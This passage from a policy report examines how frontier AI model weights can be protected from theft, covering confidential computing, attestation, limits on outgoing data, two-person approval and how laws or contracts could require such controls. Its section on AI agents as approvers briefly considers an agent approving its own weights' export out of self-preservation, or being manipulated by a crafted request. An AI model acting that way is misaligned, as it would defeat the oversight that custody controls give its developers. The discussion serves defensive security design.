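Outsiders may also be able to reach the memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a research proposal for protecting weights during use, describes the security of weights in accelerator memory as still largely unaddressed. The possible routes it lists are other customers' virtual machines, accelerators on the same internal network, and devices that observe the connections between chips. It proposes breaking up and rearranging the weights in memory, which should make raw data harder to piece together. But the serving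 software has to know the arrangement, so this would not stop an insider who controls that software.

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a device like an HSM for AI models. The weights would exist only inside this tamperproof device, which could run and fine-tune the model but could not output its weights. RAND compares this with how organisations protect the private keys of root certificate authorities, and suggests it would be far more robust than the other approaches in its report. The device would give weights a protected boundary like the one payment keys have, but in 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

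RAND's specification calls for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has only four levels, so anyone who copies the specification into a rule should correct this.

### Confidential computing

The closest commercially available option is confidential computing, in which a processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts or isolates its contents so that even the machine's administrator can't read them. The hardware can also produce signed evidence of what is running there, which is called attestation. Almost all the experts RAND consulted saw confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, though at the time it was not ready for production use on GPUs.

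The hardware has improved since then. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, was the first system to extend this protection across a whole rack, including the links between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A model too large for one chip can therefore stay inside one protected area. NVIDIA now lists the system as in full production. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, protected workloads run at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. If most workloads come close to that, the slowdown is no longer a strong argument against the technology.

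A company can use attestation to decide where its keys may go. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open specification for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for models that run on a customer's machines, where the developer has only a contract to rely on. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

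1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, the service that hands out decryption keys, for a single-use challenge.
2. The machine's processors sign evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for receiving the reply.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them and whether the evidence is fresh.
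4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

This in effect automates the decision about whether to allow decryption in a new place. People agree on the conditions once, and the broker applies them at every start. The measurement works like a fingerprint, so even a small change to the software should produce a mismatch. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE adds in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the decision also has to remain valid through software updates.

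OPAQUE has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and that its 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing all 91 shows that the logic works, but doesn't show that a company's own machines are secure. To check that, an assessor would have to run the exchange on the hardware that will hold the weights.

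Attestation also depends on secrets inside the chips. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false evidence on an unprotected machine, and the broker can't distinguish it from real evidence. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. RAND's first condition for using confidential computing was protection against physical attack, which GPU versions lacked in 2024.

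RAND also requires that the key that encrypts the weights be generated inside the protected area and never stored anywhere else, which is harder to reconcile with these products. In the design that NVIDIA describes, as in OPAQUE's, a broker holds the key and releases it into protected memory. The practical reason is storage. If each of 500 running copies had its own key, the company would need 500 separately encrypted files, totaling a petabyte. But whoever controls the broker can send the key elsewhere, so the rules on dual control have to cover the broker as well as the HSM behind it.

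The company's own staff are the hardest to guard against. NVIDIA offers an arrangement in which AI developers operate and verify the protected machines themselves, while the owner of the building or cloud stays outside the trusted boundary. This protects the weights from that owner, but not from an engineer at the AI company who can add a program to the approved list, because the hardware will protect an approved program even if it is malicious.

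Finally, a company may use chips that don't all offer the same protection, and a thief can choose the least protected machine that holds a full copy. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 noted that the AI developer Anthropic used chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. Google may have added it since.

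### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also make the weights hard to move. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are a large file, such limits make them slow to copy out. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult, even for an intruder who has already broken into much of its network.

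RAND suggests limiting the total output of researchers who run their own programs on the weights to, for example, less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, so taking the whole file would need a century. RAND also advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the original. A thief could take a copy one-tenth the size in ten years, and the company would have to lower the limit to 2 gigabytes a year to make that take a century.

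Individual allowances can easily add up to more than such a total. In another RAND example, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte a month, and up to 50 accounts are allowed. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of the file. That would take many dishonest researchers, or one intruder who controlled many accounts. A rule should therefore cap the total as well as each person's share.

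The limit is hardest to apply to machines that serve the public, because answering customers also sends data out. For its fourth security level, RAND suggests that hardware restrict all output from a protected installation to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, or 100 gigabytes for 2 terabytes of weights. An installation that sends a million users 10 kilobytes of text each per day would reach that limit in ten days. The company could spread its users over more installations, but each would hold another copy of the weights. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

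File size also gives less protection than it appears to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed far more than standard practice suggests, so a limit based on the original size may be much too high.

Since a service has to send out a lot of text, another approach is to check that text for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes doing this on a separate verification server. The method does not prevent theft, but detecting hidden messages would let a company act before a slow leak was complete. The paper presents the method as one part of a larger defence.

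None of these controls helps if someone walks out with a storage drive. To prevent that, the company needs guards and searches, as it would for any valuable object, and may need to require more than two people for access. At RAND's fourth security level, even two employees together can't reach the machines without further approval.

### Two people for code that can read weights

To guard against a program that copies weights out of memory, a company can require two people to approve every program that can read the weights. RAND includes this rule from its third security level up, and requires that nobody be able to bypass it by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Anthropic has introduced a related control, two-party authorization for access to the weights.

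Reviewers need to consider what repeated use of a function would reveal, as well as look for obvious copy commands. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. It looks harmless, but a user could call it repeatedly to extract the whole model. This kind of review takes more skill than checking that the code works.

Two reviewers can't read all the code in popular machine-learning software, which relies on many outside packages. RAND doubts that such software would pass a strict security review. A more realistic plan is to put the code that handles the weights into one small program that seldom changes, and to keep all other code away from the weights. If the company installs a new version of that program only once a month, two people have time to study each one.

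Code review works much better when combined with attestation. Review controls what enters the company's official code, but an administrator with access to a server might run something else. With attestation, the broker can release keys only to software that two people have approved, so the administrator's altered version gets no key. Attestation also depends on review, because it proves only that a machine is running the listed software, not that the software is safe.

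Measuring the approved program at startup doesn't protect the weights from an intruder who later exploits a flaw to take control of the running program. The measurement was correct when it was taken, and the weights are already in memory. The broker can refuse the next request for a key, but it can't recover weights that have already been copied off the machine.

RAND's fourth security level would require at least 24 hours between proposing a change and accepting it. Without this delay, an intruder who has taken over two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay also holds up urgent security fixes, so the company may have to take the affected servers offline while it waits.

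### Can an AI agent approve a request?

RAND's rules and most other rules on dual control refer to people. NIST's draft definition of split knowledge is looser, since it allows an "entity" to hold a share and counts a software process as an entity. Anthropic's announcement uses "party" without defining it. None of these sources settles whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with its own access to other systems, may approve a request. An HSM that counts signatures would accept one from an agent with the right credentials.

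There is a reasonable case for involving agents. An agent can read every request in full and check its destination against the approved list at any hour, without getting bored. If two human approvers would both wrongly accept 50 out of 10,000 dangerous requests, an agent that caught 90 per cent of those 50 would let only five through.

In that calculation, the agent can block a request, but its approval doesn't replace either of the two human approvals. A faulty or manipulated agent therefore causes delay rather than theft, provided the people don't become careless because they rely on it. If the agent's approval does replace one of the human approvals, a single dishonest person may be able to steal the weights.

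Whoever writes an approving agent's instructions or holds its credentials can decide how it votes. The requester also writes part of what the agent reads, and may be able to word a request so that the agent accepts it. The company also cannot dismiss or prosecute an agent, so dual control loses much of its deterrent effect.

It is also hard to say when two agents are different. A company can run a hundred copies of one model, each with its own account and signing key. An HSM would count two of these copies as two approvers, but a request that deceives one would probably deceive the other. Two models from different developers should be more independent, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

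An agent that runs on the weights it is supposed to guard might approve its own export if someone had tampered with the model or training had left it with a tendency to preserve itself. If the agent held a key share, it also couldn't provide that share after a power failure. The company would need three shares to decrypt the weights, and the agent can't start until they are decrypted.

An agent should not hold a share, because an administrator of its server could read the share, as with any share that a machine holds. The share might also end up in the agent's logs.

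A rule that says only "two people" leaves room for an approver who tells an agent to accept everything on their behalf. To settle the question, it should say that:

- only approvals by people count, and each person must confirm theirs with a physical act that software cannot perform, such as touching a security key;
- an agent may block or delay a request, but may not approve one or hold a share;
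- a request from an agent counts as a request from the person responsible for it, who may not also approve it.

The last point matters especially for code, because many companies count a change's author and reviewer as two people. If an agent writes the change on Alice's instructions and Alice reviews it, only one person has been involved.

### Three sample requirements

The following requirements are illustrations written for this report, not quotations from any standard. Each has a test, as requirements do in the payment industry's PIN standard.

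A requirement for the backup key could read:

> The key-encryption key for model weights may leave an HSM validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 only as shares, or wrapped for another such HSM under a key that no one person controls. Rebuilding the key from shares must take at least three people, and fewer shares than the scheme requires must reveal nothing about the key except its length. No person may hold, have held or be able to obtain more than one share, and no AI agent may hold any.

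The assessor lists everyone who has held each share since the company created the key and checks that no one has held two different shares. The assessor then compares the numbers on the sealed bags with the log and finds out who administers any device that stores a share. Staff try to restore a test key on a spare HSM with one share too few, and the attempt must fail.

A company could pass this test and still have its weights stolen by three custodians who conspire, or by one engineer with access to a running server, who would not need the key.

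A second clause could govern the places where the company decrypts its weights:

The company may release a data-encryption key only to a machine that has proved its hardware and software are on an approved list. Two people other than the requester must approve every addition to the list and every readable copy of the weights made outside the approved hardware and software. Approvals by AI agents do not count, and each approver must see which weights, software version and destination the request concerns.

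To test it, the assessor takes a production machine out of service, changes one file in the approved software and asks for a test key. The broker must refuse, and it must also refuse when the unmodified software runs on a machine that isn't on the list. The assessor then tries to add an entry to the list in three separate ways: with only one approval, with the requester as the second approver, and with an agent's credentials. The assessor also picks some past additions and asks each approver separately what they approved and why. Approvers who can't answer probably signed without reading the request.

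This control would not stop an attacker who had extracted a signing key from an approved chip or deceived both approvers. It also does not protect against a flaw in the approved software.

The third requirement deals with the weights in memory:

> Two people who did not write a change must approve it before the company installs it in any software that can read decrypted weights. At least 24 hours must pass between proposal and installation. If an AI agent wrote the change, the person who directed the agent counts as its author. No account may be able to bypass these steps. Network hardware must limit the total data that leaves the machines that run this software each year to a figure that the company has justified in writing.

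The best test here is an attempted theft. The company puts a 2-terabyte file of random numbers on a test server with the same controls as the real servers. The assessor asks the administrator with the most privileges to run an unapproved program and send the file to an outside computer, then records how many gigabytes left before something stopped the transfer. RAND recommends regular attempts of this kind, both by software and by people who look for creative routes. The assessor should also check whether the company's written justification bases its limit on the full size of the weights or on the smallest copy that would be useful to a thief.

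Two reviewers could miss a well-disguised change, or agree to let it through. A patient thief could stay below the limit for years, though the model might be out of date by the time it was fully copied. Someone who removed an accelerator from its rack or attached a probe to it would not need to use the network.

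## What AI security guidance and law now ask, and what could carry a custody rule

Several published guides advise that more than one person approve access to frontier weights, and some AI companies report doing this. But the European Union's code for general-purpose AI and the state laws in California and New York don't name such a rule. To make requirements like the three samples binding, governments or customers would have to impose them through purchasing, private contracts or legislation, and decide how much detail to include.

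### RAND's five levels

Much current guidance builds on the five security levels for model weights that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers sorted attackers by their resources and asked roughly thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies what it would take to stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules on keys | Rules on people |
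|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis | Access for relevant groups only, with a log |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | A hardware security key to log in |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keys on dedicated devices | Several people approve each full copy; two approve sensitive code |
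| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Key generated and kept inside the protected area of a processor | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | Nobody works on the system alone |

Rules requiring two or more people first appear at Level 3, where RAND begins to count employees among the attackers. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at Level 2, but the measures at that level are not designed to stop them. RAND does not mention splitting a key at any level.

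The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

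RAND warns that its levels "do not represent a standard" and are meant only to relate security measures to likely results. RAND set up no process for checking whether a company meets a level, so a company that announces it has reached Level 3 is giving its own opinion.

In 2024 RAND thought Level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it.

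### What later guidance kept and dropped

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies at home and abroad published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They advised organisations to encrypt model weights and store the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". The advice covers where to keep the keys but not who may request decryption. A company could follow this advice by using an HSM that decrypts for any program with the right password.

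NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely, SP 800-218A, lists multiparty authorization as one of several possible protections for weights, alongside encryption and isolated networks. Each developer chooses among them based on its own view of the risk. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts NIST's SP 800-53 control catalogue to a particular use. One for AI developers would be a natural place to require dual authorization for weights, since no SP 800-53 baseline requires it. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, is less suited to a custody rule because it is organised around security outcomes, not specific controls.

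RAND's later guide recommends less strict controls on people than its 2024 security levels do. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of every kind, not just frontier models, and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks. Its table of 19 controls for model weights includes hardware-based encryption and access based on roles and privileges. The table does not mention two-person approval, split keys or HSMs. A company could implement all 19 controls and still let one authorised administrator copy the weights.

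The techniques and know-how behind a model are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to cover them. An employee can pass on a technique in a short conversation, and no key can prevent that. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, so that fewer people know the whole of any technique.

### A draft standard for the highest level

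The most explicit text on two-person control of weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse it. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to add.

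One addition is AC-3(2), NIST's control on dual authorization. Thiergart and colleagues apply it especially to operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. At least one person approving an operation on the weights must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. The draft's reason for the rule is that private companies cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can.

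The draft lets companies enforce dual authorization through either split knowledge or an approval process. But a company that only split its key could still let a single engineer use it once the custodians had loaded it.

The draft also lets each company decide which operations need two people. It does not require more than two approvers for any operation, say whether the requester may be one of them, or include a test for an assessor to carry out. It would help to add the requirement in NIST's SP 800-130 to explain why fewer approvers are not enough.

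The draft's physical rules are more definite. Two authorised people must be present at all times in any area where staff can reach protected information, and visitors need a cleared escort. Where a company encrypts traffic between its sites, it must use two devices from different suppliers, both validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3. For other cryptography, Thiergart and colleagues defer to existing frameworks, so the draft itself sets no validation level for the HSM that holds the weight keys.

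Large transfers of weights between sites must use encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards". The payment industry's PIN standard could supply the missing detail, since it already has rules for sending a device by a different route from the cards that enable it.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company sets a security goal that covers threats from insiders. The company also encrypts unreleased weights, stores the keys on a trusted platform module (a chip that protects keys inside one computer), and limits how many people have direct access to the weights.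 The code does not name two-person approval or split keys.

Each company explains in its own framework how it will meet the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. A company could commit to two-person approval by including it in such a framework.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not prescribe a method, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

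A company's own wording can therefore become enforceable. If it writes that two people approve every export of the weights, the state can penalise an export that only one person approved. A violation is much harder to prove if the company writes only that it uses "appropriate access controls". A cautious lawyer would advise the vaguer wording, so the law may discourage the precise promises that outsiders could check.

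New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law, it also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

| Text | Force | Two-person approval | Split keys | HSM or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (2024) | Research | Yes, from Level 3 | No | HSM-like device at Level 5 |
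| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Government advice | Not in its clause on key storage | Not in that clause | HSM |
| SP 800-218A | Government advice | As one option | No | No |
| Hodgson and colleagues, controls for weights | Advice | No | No | Hardware-based encryption |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Voluntary draft | Yes | As one way to enforce approval | Hardware-protected key store in AI chips |
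| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with a law | No | No | Trusted platform module |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Law | No | No | No |

### What companies promise and what they report

Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for controlling access to model weights. The company planned to use multi-party authorization and compulsory code review so that nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware authentication device and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic called the plan non-binding and said many of its security measures were already in place, without saying which. In May 2025 it reported that two-party authorization was among its controls.

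Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a broader public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. That edition also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which applied to the company's more capable models. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. From May 2025, according to Anthropic, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Two-party authorization makes theft harder for these insiders too, but the company did not promise that its defences would stop them.

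Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though "specifics may change". It could therefore replace two-party authorization with something it considers at least as strong. It also publishes security goals in a separate roadmap and grades its own progress toward them, but calls them "not hard commitments".

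OpenAI reported a similar practice in a June 2024 account of how it secures its research infrastructure. Staff needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and the access expired after a set time. OpenAI did not promise in that account to keep the practice. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed security controls as examples, so the company could choose others.

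The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead matches dangerous capabilities to security "generally aligned" with particular RAND levels. RAND's Level 3 includes approval by several people, but this wording does not commit Google DeepMind to that measure, because a company can be generally aligned with a list of dozens of measures while leaving out any one of them.

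### Government purchasing

The US government could make custody rules a condition of buying AI services, similar to how it already requires FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic modules. For example, an agency could buy only from developers that keep their weight keys in Level 3 HSMs and require two people to approve exports.

Accredited laboratories would test the HSM, as they do now, but the agency would need someone else to check the approvers. The independent assessors who already examine cloud services for the government could do this.

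Deciding which copies the contract covers would be harder. A contract usually protects the government's information and the systems that handle it. If a developer runs its model for an agency in a well-guarded data centre and for other customers in an ordinary one, a thief could steal the weights from the ordinary one. To protect the weights, the agency would have to set conditions for every copy, including those unrelated to its own work. A developer with little federal business might refuse the contract rather than accept those conditions.

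Standards for validated products also change slowly; the move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 took about seven years. An agency can change its contract terms much sooner, at the next purchase or renewal.

### Contracts with paid assessors

The payment industry's rules work because the card brands control networks that companies need, and a processor that ignores the PIN standard risks losing its place in them. No organisation has the same power over AI developers, although cloud providers, chip makers, insurers and large customers all have some influence.

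Cloud providers could most easily cut a developer off, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build models or invest in companies that do. A developer might reasonably object to showing its security arrangements to a competitor. Insurers and large corporate customers have fewer conflicts of interest but less power. A bank could insist on a custody assessment before signing a contract, but a developer with many other customers could refuse.

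Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could review developers' safety arguments under voluntary arrangements in the short run. To check compliance with a custody rule, assessors could inspect records and watch staff restore a test key, as they do for payment companies. But the developer would choose and pay the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the payment industry.

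A private body can act quickly, as Visa did when it put version 3.1 of the PIN standard into effect on its release. A larger revision takes longer; the payment industry's new key management standard appeared 15 months after the first request for comments.

### A statute or licence

A legislature could bind every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that sell nothing to the government. It could assign testing to a regulator's staff or to approved auditors. Anthropic favours something like this in the longer run, with third parties deciding which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to align their standards of evidence, because developers might otherwise move towards the weakest rules.

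A regulator can also bring in people whom the company does not control. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry restrict insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate research. Two employees cannot fully enforce such restrictions on a CEO they both ultimately work for. The South African Reserve Bank dealt with a similar problem at Postbank by requiring an independent auditor to witness every key ceremony. A regulator could require the same when an AI company creates or restores a weight key.

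The same case shows how hard it can be to enforce a licence. If hospitals and businesses depended on an AI developer's services, a regulator would face the same pressure that made the Reserve Bank keep extending Postbank's deadline. Fines, or a ban on deploying new models until the developer fixes the fault, would be more credible threats than a shutdown.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it was due to take effect. If a statute fixed the number of approvers or named an edition of FIPS, correcting a mistake could take as long. A better statute would set the basic duty and let a regulator maintain the technical clauses.

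| Route | Who could impose it | Who would test it | How fast it could change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy AI services | Laboratories for the HSM; separate assessors for people | Years for a product standard; at renewal for a contract | Developers can decline the business |
| Private contracts | Cloud providers, insurers or large customers | Assessors whom the developer pays | At once for a small change; more than a year for a large one | Nobody has the card brands' power |
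| Statute or licence | Legislatures and regulators | Regulators or approved auditors | Slowly for a statute; faster for a regulator's technical rules | Regulators may not dare to shut a developer down |

The three routes can support one another. The PIN standard, a private rulebook, already relies on FIPS certificates for HSMs. A regulator could accept both these certificates and assessors' reports as evidence.

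### How much detail to write down

Anthropic argues for flexible duties, saying that at this stage of AI development it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which protections will then be needed. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead of following a fixed list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what protection against a given attacker would probably require and leaves each organisation to decide whether that protection is worth its cost.

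Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports this view. The policy required model evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. Anthropic said this produced better evaluations than meeting the deadline would have, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

On the other hand, Anthropic could report a three-day delay only because the policy set a date, rather than requiring it to evaluate models "regularly". Anthropic also acknowledges that under a flexible approach, developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. RAND raised a similar concern about leaving security to each company, because one team's unusual view could affect many people outside that team.

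Companies also need detailed requirements so they can plan ahead. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and protective features in AI chips. A chip maker can't add these features after finishing the design, and its engineers can't work out what to build from an instruction to make chips "secure enough".

The case for flexibility is much weaker for key custody than for evaluating AI models. Two-person rules for keys are decades old, and a test such as trying to restore a key with one share too few has a clear result. Limits on outgoing data are less settled, so a rule could reasonably specify the details of custody and require each developer to justify its data limit.

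### The payment industry's middle course

Since version 4.0, published in 2022, PCI DSS has let companies meet most of its requirements through either a defined approach, which sets out a method and its tests, or a customised approach, in which they design their own control to meet a stated objective. For keys that people handle by hand, the defined method is split knowledge and dual control, and the objective is that nobody can learn a key or use it alone.

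A company that chooses the customised approach must describe its control, analyse the risks and show that the control works. The assessor then has to devise suitable tests. This takes more skill than following published ones, and the results are harder to compare between companies.

For model weights, the objective could be that no one person can obtain a readable copy. The defined method would require approval from two people other than the requester. A developer that built a device with no function for exporting weights could use the customised approach instead. The assessor would then try to get weights out of the device, and would not need to count approvals for an operation the device could not perform.

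The wording of the objective would matter a great deal, because an assessor can test whether one person can obtain a copy but can test little about "appropriate protection". The EU code also lets companies substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, but the company first judges for itself whether they do, without needing an assessor to agree.

### The cost to research

Two-person approval takes little staff time if the operation is rare. If a company exports weights 30 times a year and two approvers each spend half an hour on every request, approval takes 30 hours of staff time a year. A 24-hour wait for every change to software that can read the weights could slow work far more. If a research team needs 40 such changes, each depending on the last, the waits alone add 40 days.

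RAND found that experts disagreed most about the measures at Levels 4 and 5 that would slow work or hinder collaboration. It suggests that better tools could reduce the conflict. A researcher who can run an experiment through a restricted interface does not need a copy of the weights, so nobody has to approve giving them one.

The draft standard for Level 5, by Thiergart and colleagues, would change daily work much more. It bans interactive programming on the isolated systems that hold the weights, where staff may run only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature. Researchers could still experiment quickly elsewhere on the protected network. The limits on moving data might also make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Most of these burdens come from isolating the weights, and a company could adopt two-person custody of its keys without them.

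Competition makes even moderate burdens harder to accept. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has therefore promised to meet its industry-wide recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. A custody rule that applied to all these developers would reduce this problem, because competitors would face the same delay.

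### What companies can safely publish

Outsiders can't judge a custody rule they know nothing about, but a full description could help a thief. RAND calls for companies at Level 4 and above to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive and to run some monitoring systems that most employees can't see. For the same reason, Anthropic described its planned controls only in general terms. SB 53 lets developers remove details from their published frameworks to protect their security.

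A company can safely publish more about key custody than about monitoring. A thief who learns that a key needs three of five shares knows how many custodians to recruit, but not who they are. The rule still protects the key because three custodians have to agree to use it, just as a cipher still works when everyone knows the algorithm. But a thief who learns that a monitoring alarm goes off at 10 gigabytes can copy less than that and avoid setting it off.

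A developer could therefore publish the number of approvers, the operations they must approve and whether an assessor's tests succeeded. It should keep confidential the custodians' names, where they store their shares and its alarm settings. If an assessor finds that one administrator can get around the quorum, the developer and any regulator need to know immediately, but the public report should wait until the developer has fixed the fault.
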